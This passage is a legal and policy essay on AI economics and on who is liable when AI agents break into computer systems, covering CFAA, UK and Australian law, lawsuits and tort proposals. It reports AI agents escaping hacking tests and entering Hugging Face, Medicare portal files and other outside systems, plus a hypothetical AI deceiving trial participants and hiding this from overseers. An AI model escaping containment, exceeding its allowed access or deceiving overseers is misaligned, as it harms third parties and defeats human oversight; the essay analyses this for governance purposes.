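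Even with the right formula, the system could not carry out the remedy, because it cannot levy a tax or pay a pension. If it refused to do the work, the firm would buy a more compliant product. Korinek and Balwit also want some rules to apply to AI systems directly. This makes sense for lending, where an auditor can test an algorithm for bias more easily than a group of loan officers. But an auditor testing the system that replaced the forty would find nothing wrong, because it processes every invoice correctly. In practice, economic policy is the only remedy. Korinek and Balwit count taxes and subsidies among the ways to achieve social alignment, so they would not consider this a defeat for it.

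Some people fear a more extreme outcome, in which a few companies control highly capable AI that obeys them. This would deepen inequality a great deal only if AI replaced workers more than it helped them, its sellers could keep prices high, and governments left the profits alone. The income would then go to shareholders, and shareholding is far more concentrated than wages. The richest tenth of American households own about two-thirds of all household wealth. Obedience matters here because owners have always needed employees, who can strike or quit, and would need far fewer of them if they had reliable machines.

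The evidence for the first condition so far covers only young workers in some occupations, and economists dispute even that. Competition authorities can act on the second when companies merge or shut out rivals, but American law allows a company to dominate a market by having the best product. The third is a political choice, and a harder one if the companies' wealth buys them influence over it. Korinek and Balwit think that if AI displaced all human labour, nearly everyone would agree that people must first have enough to live on. Success at direct alignment would therefore leave the distribution of income to politics, though this does not show that attention to alignment crowds out attention to inequality.

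### Effects on cooperation

Wages are only part of what people get from work. Jonker, a business ethicist at the Wharton School, argues that workplaces also teach people to get along with strangers who disagree with them, a skill they need as citizens. *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface* (Jonker, 2023) examines the norms, practices and technologies through which people cooperate, such as an office door. When someone who could shut the door leaves it open, colleagues know they are welcome. An open-plan office removes this signal, and people put on headphones.

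Jonker conjectures that automation may cut out the people who used to connect others. Traders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange once stood in a pit, caught each other's eye and relied on their reputations. Now many send orders to an anonymous electronic market, where an algorithm may be on the other side of the trade. He also suspects that habits formed with machines spread to people, so that a servile assistant with a woman's name could affect what users expect of women. He presents both ideas as hypotheses for research.

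Jonker argues that adding cooperation to a system's goals as another human value would not be enough, because engineers who study alignment look at what a system does, whereas these effects depend on how people and institutions respond to it. People also form and revise their goals by working together, so developers cannot simply collect those goals beforehand and build them in.

Remote work isn't AI, but it provides some of the evidence his argument lacks. By one estimate that Lambert and Schindler cite, the average worker would give up about 8% of their pay for the option to work remotely. But software engineers who sat near their teammates got 18.3% more feedback on their work, and the younger ones gained most. If Lambert and Schindler are right, a technology that suited people already in work has made it harder for others to start. A chatbot that answers a junior employee's questions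 could have a similar effect, because her senior colleagues would have got to know her by answering them. Employers can address this without changing the software. In another study that Lambert and Schindler cite, spending one day a month in the office made remote workers more productive and led them to talk more with their managers.

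## Who is answerable when an AI agent breaks into a computer system?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, though nobody at either company had asked them to. Most rich countries outlawed such break-ins decades ago, but legislators wrote those laws with human intruders in mind, and guilt under them depends on what somebody intended or knew.

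### When a person gives the order

Suppose a man tells an agent to get into his former employer's payroll system and copy everyone's salary. Under the main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), it doesn't matter whether he knows how the agent does it, because he intended to enter a computer without permission and take information from it. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a guide by the law firm Alston & Bird for companies that use agents, treats such misuse as the easy case, in which courts will probably see the agent as a tool. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI this way. Existing law already covered this conduct, and the order created no new offence.

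The company that made the model will usually escape conviction, because prosecutors generally have to prove that someone accused of aiding a crime meant it to succeed, not just that they knew about it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its filters, and several of its officers were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A company that sells a general-purpose model to everyone looks much more like FedEx.

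### Three disclosures

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. For the test, it had reduced their safeguards and left them only one link to the internet. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr, the models got out through that link on July 9 and entered Hugging Face's systems two days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the agents were its own, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026).

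Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that the company alerted the FBI. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking it to preserve its records. One of them, the Alabama Attorney General (2026), also issued a subpoena on August 24.

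OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. A configuration error had left some tests connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. The attorneys general addressed their letter to OpenAI, not Anthropic.

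The Australian case came to light last, although it happened before the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent collecting public data on medical spending got into private files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to June 19, based on documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had an internal record of it by August 12 and emailed the government on September 10, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it.

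The email went to a low-level public inbox, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, then took four days to investigate and tell the country's cyber-security authorities. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has considered whether the agent broke Australian law. Some press accounts conclude that it did not, but the police did not say so.

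### Whose intent?

Most elements of the CFAA offence are easy to find in the Hugging Face case. The statute covers practically any computer connected to the internet, Hugging Face had not given permission, and the agents took information. It is harder to show that somebody accessed the computer *intentionally*. A company can commit the offence through its staff, but OpenAI's staff had designed the test to contain the models. The models cannot be defendants, whatever goal they were pursuing.

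Cohen and colleagues at Ballard Spahr think prosecutors could avoid this problem by using a part of the statute that mentions recklessness. They argue that a company takes a known risk when it disables the safeguards of a model built to exploit software flaws and leaves it a route to the internet. But that part of the statute applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and then "recklessly causes damage", so prosecutors would still have to prove that the entry was intentional.

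Their two precedents are limited because both defendants meant to reach other people's computers and were surprised only by the damage, whereas OpenAI was surprised that its models had got into anyone's computers at all. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he had planned. An appeals court upheld his conviction. In 2021 a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update from Porsche that had unintentionally damaged a car.

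British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, which OpenAI does not seem to have had. Another section of the Act covers recklessness, but again only recklessness about the damage.

| Law | State of mind about the entry | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, taking information | Intent | No damage required |
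| CFAA, reckless damage | Intent | Recklessness |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intent, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised | No damage required |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intent or recklessness |
| Negligence (civil) | Carelessness is enough | Carelessness is enough |

Mishcon de Reya asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should itself be an offence. Such an offence would fill the gap in the first column.

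### Vague orders and earlier warnings

Many cases will fall between a user ordering a hack and a user being completely surprised by one. In August 2026 a man in Australia asked his AI assistant to get him into a fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another person's place. The man may never have thought about how the agent would get him in.

In cases like this, Alston & Bird expect courts to consider whether the intrusion was so predictable that the user can fairly be said to have taken part knowingly. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can also treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine might apply to a company that suspects its agents of breaking into websites and stops reading their activity logs, but it is unlikely to apply to the man who wanted to exercise.

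A company that has ignored warnings or disabled controls is therefore in a weaker position than one facing its first incident, and every developer has had a warning since the Hugging Face incident. Criminal law has long punished people who ignore warnings about deadly risks. Just Security describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two large dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court held that the charge required only that she knew she was endangering someone's life.

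Companies have fared better. In the 1980 trial over three deaths in a Ford Pinto, the prosecution argued that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous, but the jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, and found no basis for charging the company. Even so, homicide law can punish recklessness without intent to harm. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant it to break in. The gap in criminal law is therefore widest for intrusions that kill nobody, which include all those disclosed in 2026.

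### Suing for carelessness

A negligence claim does not require intent. The injured organisation must show that the company owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a loss the law compensates. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, whose test for exceptional technologies came up earlier, says that American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its developers strictly liable. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is harder while the industry is working out what reasonable care means, but Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls.

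Another law professor, Anat Lior, argues that courts need not understand a model's inner workings to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer that somebody was careless. A court could reason similarly about an agent that gets into a stranger's computer, at least if the agent was supposed to be confined to a sealed test.

The kind of loss also makes compensation harder to get. Most of what a victim spends after an intrusion goes to investigating and repairing its systems, and courts often reject negligence claims for financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The CFAA allows victims to recover these costs, but only if they prove a violation, which again raises the question of intent. Congress also barred CFAA suits over negligently designed software. If nobody intended an agent's intrusion, the victim may therefore be unable to recover its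 costs under either the CFAA or negligence law.

Agency law looks more promising at first. An employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits while doing his job, even in a way the employer has forbidden. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival bus anyway and caused a collision. The company had to pay because he had been doing its work, though badly. An AI agent that uses forbidden means to finish an assigned task is in much the same position as the driver.

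But an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense, because only a person can be one. American courts generally treat software as an instrument of whoever uses it. If courts extended the rule to software, a developer would have to pay for its agents' intrusions no matter how careful it had been. That would amount to strict liability, so Calo's prediction probably applies here too.

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

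California has taken a narrower approach. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law creates no new grounds for suing, so the plaintiff must still prove every element of an existing claim.

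Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, is relying on AB 316 in a suit it filed against OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains the legal theory. California's computer-crime statute applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or *causes it to be accessed*. OpenAI ran the agents, so it arguably caused the access, and AB 316 prevents it from blaming the agents. LASST wants the court to order OpenAI to prevent further hacking, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

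LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Even if that is true, OpenAI could reply that it did not know the agents were entering Hugging Face. LASST may also struggle to show that it has the right to sue, because the statute gives the civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computers.

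California has sued OpenAI on claims that don't require the state to prove an intentional intrusion. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on November 16, alleging that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Public nuisance is an old claim that governments have brought over hazards such as lead paint. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and misled consumers. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

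IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. Most of the 80 may have harmed nobody, and no court has examined the figures. If the figures are right, OpenAI had a record of warnings rather like Knoller's.

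The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. The state is also seeking an injunction, a more powerful remedy because it could prevent further harm by requiring OpenAI to change how it tests agents.

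### Amazon v. Perplexity

The closest American precedent is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, under the CFAA and California's computer-crime statute. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account with the customer's password and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the agent, and it alleges that the access continued.

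The trial court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. It found that Amazon would probably succeed on some of its claims, because a customer's consent might not authorise the agent once Amazon has refused permission. Alston & Bird note that the court applied existing computer-access law and did not treat the agent as falling outside it. The court also did not require proof that a person had directed each visit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

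The case cannot settle who is answerable for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, whichever side wins on appeal. Perplexity built Comet to enter customers' accounts and knew that Amazon objected, so the two companies are disputing whose permission counts. Hugging Face plainly gave no permission, so the question there would be whether anyone at OpenAI intended the entry. The appeal also concerns only a preliminary injunction, which leaves the final decision for trial, and a civil ruling does not establish that prosecutors could prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

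### The company that need not report

Victims cannot use any of these claims if they do not know about the intrusion. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure had not detected the intrusions into their systems, and the Australian government learned about the Medicare portal intrusion from OpenAI.

Australian law puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers a breach. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must report a breach of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm, and operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents, in the worst cases within 12 hours. A company whose agent breaks into someone else's system does not have to report it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the Australian parliament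 in October and said they would welcome a law requiring them to report. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the Medicare breach at the hearing and described new internal controls.

The gap may be even wider than that comparison suggests. If a private company had been in Services Australia's position, privacy law might not have required either side to report the break-in, because the agent in the Medicare case does not seem to have reached personal information.

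On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It has not published the review. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations include mandatory reporting, but under the third, the government need only "consider" it (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the published recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

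Besides the reporting rule, Australia has announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies that report on time would probably get some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a developer that found an old intrusion in its records would have a reason not to report it.

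The reporting duty would cover "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, so it counts as special treatment in the sense used here, though a very mild form. On Kapoor and Narayanan's scale, it has none of the features of an extraordinary intervention, because it would apply after something has gone wrong, fall on the company responsible and come from an ordinary statute. Some laws on frontier models already require similar reports.

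The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The idea comes from bribery law. Since July 2011, a British company has been criminally liable if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Australia introduced a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024.

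The bribery offences depend on a person having committed a crime, but an AI model cannot commit one. Parliament would therefore have to define "harmful conduct" without requiring a guilty mind. A court could then judge the company's precautions without having to look for an intention that nobody had.

### Can liability prevent the next intrusion?

Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can deal with much of the problem. The test intrusions give his view considerable support. OpenAI left a route from the test to the internet, and Anthropic failed to notice that some of its tests were online. These are ordinary security failures, and fixing them is cheap compared with a lawsuit. A company that expects to pay for the damage when a model escapes a test has good reason to run its hacking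 tests on machines with no outside connection, regardless of how its models would behave with one.

A later episode fits this view less well. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped from a training run on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. By then OpenAI had received a subpoena from one attorney general and a letter from fifteen. But no court had yet penalised the company, and two months is not long to rebuild a research system. Part of the failure was also ordinary, since OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened.

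The Medicare case did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is harder to explain as a failure of containment. OpenAI could not have sealed off an agent whose task was to collect information from public websites. It had to rely on the agent to stay out of private files, or on monitoring to catch a breach quickly. OpenAI did not detect this breach until August. A fine would give the company a reason to find a better method, but would not provide one. Direct alignment matters most in a case like this, because restricting the agent's access further would make it less useful.

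Potential victims can also reduce the damage. The Australian review recommended that agencies disconnect or separate systems that do not need to be online, which also protects them from human intruders. Kapoor and Narayanan favour this kind of defence, outside the model itself, but an agent's developer cannot count on every website having it.

Small amendments could close most of the legal gaps. Legislators could require developers to report intrusions, bar the defence that an AI acted autonomously, as California has done, and punish companies that recklessly release dangerous agents. To apply a recklessness rule, as with negligence law, a court would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable. The answer is fairly clear for a hacking test, which can be run without access to the open internet. But developers have not agreed on the right precautions for an agent that browses the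 web all day, so a judge would have little basis for assessing a company's conduct.

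## When is liability after the harm enough?

Judges have often had to set a standard of care for a new technology before its makers had agreed on one. People who think general law is enough see this as a strength, because judges base their decisions on actual accidents.

Chisholm makes this case in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group. He points out that the laws on fraud, negligence, price-fixing and fair lending have no exemption for AI, so a company that does harm through software is legally responsible for it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent because its chatbot had invented a refund policy. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, and the tribunal rejected that argument without needing an AI statute or a theory of how chatbots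 work.

In a lawsuit, the victim has a reason to present the facts and the defendant has a reason to challenge them. Chisholm argues that the thousands of judges who hear such disputes learn more from them than a central authority can by writing rules beforehand. A regulator also has to keep up with the technology. An article in Lawfare describes a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. The rule would soon miss dangerous models if new designs reached the same abilities with fewer parameters.

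Chisholm adds that regulators have lopsided incentives. If they approve a drug that kills someone, they face hearings and bad press, but if they delay a drug, nobody can name the patients who died waiting for it. He also thinks compliance costs protect big companies, which can absorb them more easily than start-ups can.

Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, argues in CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation* that existing law is enough if governments enforce it. The main obstacle he sees is Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. He would narrow that immunity and leave the rest of the law alone. Section 230 may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, because the legislators who wrote it, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it does not cover text that a company's own AI generates.

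Chisholm would accept a rule made before anyone is hurt if lawmakers named the danger, showed why current law falls short and fitted the remedy to the danger. Otherwise he would wait for experience to reveal a gap. Waiting is a good approach to mistakes about refund policies, one of which cost Air Canada only about 800 Canadian dollars, but a worse approach to harms too large for society to accept even once.

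### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, offered a way to tell these cases apart. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, treated liability and safety rules as two ways of controlling the risk of accidents. He named four factors that determine which works better:

- Who understands the risk? A firm usually knows its own operations better than an official does, so it can choose better precautions. Sometimes a public body knows more, for example about a chemical whose effects only expensive research can reveal.
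- Can the firm pay for all the harm it might do? If not, it has little reason to worry about the part it can't pay.
- Could the firm escape a lawsuit? Victims may not know who hurt them, or each may have lost too little to sue.
- What does each system cost to run? Courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator also has to inspect firms that would never have had an accident.

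Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability. There is reason to set rules in advance when a firm can't pay for the harm or nobody will sue it. Shavell thought societies' actual choices broadly fit these factors. For instance, the law relies mostly on liability when a customer slips on a wet floor, but governments regulate the storage of explosives directly.

Governments can also combine liability with regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither alone reduces risk to the right level, because the regulator does not know enough about the risk and some firms will avoid being sued or be unable to pay. A government can instead set a modest minimum standard and rely on the threat of lawsuits to push the more dangerous firms above it.

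### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's AI agent will corrupt its customers' records and cost them $200 million. The company can cut the chance to 5% by spending $10 million. This prevents $30 million of harm on average (15% of $200 million), so the precaution is worth taking. If the company has to pay for any damage it causes, it saves the same $30 million, so it has a good reason to take the precaution even if no official knows about it.

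If victims trace the damage to the company in only one case in four, the precaution saves the company $7.5 million, which is too little for the company to take it. The company will take the precaution only if it expects to pay in at least one case in three. The natural remedy is to improve investigation, for example by requiring companies to keep logs and giving enforcers the power to demand them. Courts could also multiply the damages in the cases victims do trace to make up for the cases they don't, which is a traditional reason for punitive damages.

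Now suppose a frontier model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, for example by shutting down a country's payment systems. A $300 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.2%, preventing $800 million of harm on average. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion. The precaution would save this developer an average of only $160 million (0.8% of $20 billion), which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it.

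In general, a firm that considers only its own money takes care if:

cost of care < fall in the chance of harm × amount the firm would pay × chance that it has to pay

A liable firm would pay the full harm or the value of its assets, whichever is smaller. In the disaster example, the developer needs assets above $37.5 billion for care to be financially worthwhile, since 0.8% of $37.5 billion is $300 million. If victims never trace half of such disasters to their source, the developer needs assets above $75 billion.

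| | Corrupted records | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $200 million | $100 billion |
| Cost of care | $10 million | $300 million |
| Chance of harm without and with care | 20%, 5% | 1%, 0.2% |
| Average harm prevented | $30 million | $800 million |
| Assets needed, if victims always trace the harm | $67 million | $37.5 billion |
| Share of cases victims must trace, if the firm can pay in full | 33% | 37.5% |

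The last row is nearly the same for both, so detection does not make the disaster much harder to deter. The difference is in the developer's assets. Better investigation solves the problem of the corrupted records, but the developer with $20 billion would skip the precaution even if it were certain to be caught.

The figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for frontier AI. Some developers are much richer than the one in the example. Alphabet could pay for a $100 billion disaster, so liability would give it a reason to take this precaution, though not every precaution worth taking. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, cutting its chance by 0.8 percentage points would be worth up to $80 billion to society, but a company worth $3 trillion would spend at most $24 billion on it. A rich company can also put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets.

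### Charging for the near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the American law professor Weil accepts that no court could collect damages for the largest disasters, which would bankrupt the developer or leave no working legal system. He therefore proposes collecting damages earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been far worse. The court would then award punitive damages for the disaster that the developer had risked.

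In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. It awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages, $2 billion in total, so the developer pays for the risk.

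The $2 billion award would cover the risk in full only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance of that was one in ten, a developer deciding whether to deploy the system would face an expected cost of only $200 million. The award would then have to be $20 billion to have the intended effect.

Suppose that, for the developer with $20 billion in assets, the same $300 million of care also cuts the chance of a $100 million incident from 10% to 2%. Reducing its expected loss from the disaster is worth $160 million to the developer, which is $140 million less than the care costs. Care makes the incident eight percentage points less likely, so to close that gap the developer must expect to pay $140 million ÷ 0.08 = $1.75 billion if the incident happens. That is 17.5 times the harm, made up of $100 million in compensation and $1.65 billion in punitive damages.

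This is only enough to make one precaution worthwhile. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula that would charge a developer for the whole of the risk it could not otherwise pay for:

punitive damages = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the average harm the developer could not pay for. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total harm the developer could be expected to cause and pay for. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries the developer could pay for.

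In the example, N is 1% of the $80 billion that the developer can't pay, or $800 million. CT is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. The example has only one kind of smaller incident, so the last fraction is 1. The punitive damages are $800 million × 10 = $8 billion, or 80 times the harm.

American courts would be unlikely to allow either award. Weil acknowledges that plaintiffs must prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and that they could seldom do so after an AI accident. Courts also resist punitive damages that are a high multiple of the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned an award of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. It had upheld an award of 526 times the compensation in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much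 more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that the potential harm that counted in such cases was harm to the plaintiff, and most of the victims of Weil's disaster would be other people.

Weil thinks state courts could drop the malice requirement on their own, though he considers legislation more likely. A statute could not remove the constitutional limit. A legislature might avoid that limit by imposing a fine paid to the state, but the Constitution limits fines too.

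A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen the system fail. He is right that no policy can avoid the estimate, but the damages under his proposal depend heavily on it. If the jury in the example put the chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, the punitive damages would fall from $8 billion to $800 million, too little to make the developer take care.

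Weil sees a more basic limit, which is that the proposal depends on warning shots, smaller harms that reveal a larger danger. Developers who expect few warning shots also expect few punitive awards. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepts that liability might also lead companies to prevent the small incidents without doing much about the larger danger. His formula is meant to counter this by giving weight to EP.

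Some harms would give nobody a claim. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases something dangerous. Weil says that no court would plausibly hold Meta liable and that direct regulation of published models may therefore be warranted.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under negligence law, a person injured by an AI system has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Deciding not to build the system does not count as one. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that developers should instead be strictly liable, as people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger already are.

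His best argument is that strict liability gives developers a reason to find new precautions. Under negligence law, a court asks whether a developer followed established safety practices, so a developer that follows them has little to gain from looking for better ones. This difference matters more for alignment than for most hazards, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliable.

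van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, were more cautious, and Weil's article was a reply to theirs. They worried that strict liability might hold back innovation. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that AI brings to people other than its developers. Weil would reward those benefits with subsidies instead of letting developers off some of the harm.

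Like Anat Lior, Ramakrishnan would let a model's behaviour count as evidence that its developer was careless. If the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further proof, but the developer could still show that it had been careful.

Strict liability does not help when a firm can't pay. The calculations above already assume strict liability, and a negligence rule would do slightly better. If courts applied that rule perfectly, a careful developer would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, so taking care would reduce its expected liability by $200 million (1% of $20 billion) instead of $160 million. Care would then be worthwhile once the developer had $30 billion in assets, rather than $37.5 billion.

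Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of money directly. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model. An insurer covering the whole $100 billion would have to charge at least $1 billion if the developer took no precautions, and at least $200 million if it took them. Spending $300 million on precautions could therefore save the developer $800 million in premiums.

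This works only if the insurer can check the precautions and estimate the risk, with no past disasters to go by. Few insurers could pay $100 billion on a single policy. An insurer that refused cover would also decide whether the model could be released, much as a licensing agency would. Weil accepts that the scheme is partly regulation in advance.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear reactor operators must buy insurance, but Congress limited their liability, and the public bears much of the risk above the limit. Weil thinks a similar limit would be a mistake for AI. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can use safety rules to make up for the limit on liability, but they have no comparable rules for very capable AI.

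Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, in which frontier companies together cover the damages that one of them can't pay, with the riskier companies paying more. A formula would estimate each company's risk from figures such as computing power and AI revenue, much as the American deposit insurer uses a formula to set what banks pay. In the disaster example, the developer at fault would still lose only its $20 billion, so its own incentives would not change. But its rivals would owe the other $80 billion, which would give them a strong reason to insist that it take care. They might also use their influence over other developers to keep newcomers out.

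*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing developers' liability in return for safety measures. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers who chose to join, and certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. The protection described covers misuse, so a developer whose agent broke into a computer on its own would need another defence.

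### Does the whole technology need approval?

Liability deals with one harm at a time. Arbel and colleagues argue that society also needs to regulate AI as a technology, because its separate harms add up to something larger. For example, a person who loses money to a cloned voice may be able to sue the fraudster, but nobody can sue over the resulting loss of trust in telephone calls. Similarly, a job applicant may be able to challenge one employer's software, but it is harder to challenge the combined effect of many employers using programs with the same bias.

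Arbel and colleagues also doubt that a legislature can keep up by passing a law for each use. A developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model or confine the model to its intended uses. Researchers spent roughly $200 removing the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for about $5 million. The altered model gave them step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, though Arbel and colleagues note that instructions are not the hardest part of making a bioweapon.

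They think enforcement after the harm is too weak by itself because courts lack resources, the wrongdoer is often hard to trace, cases are slow, and penalties may be too low. They still value lawsuits as an early warning, since an injured person can usually get a dangerous system noticed faster by suing than by lobbying. But they want regulators to review a system's design, training and testing before release, and to license the development of new systems.

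Liability misses dangerous failures that hurt nobody, as an example from Arbel and colleagues shows. During an OpenAI training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce the worst possible output. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an event as a major accident. But nobody could sue because nobody was hurt, and Weil's punitive damages would not apply.

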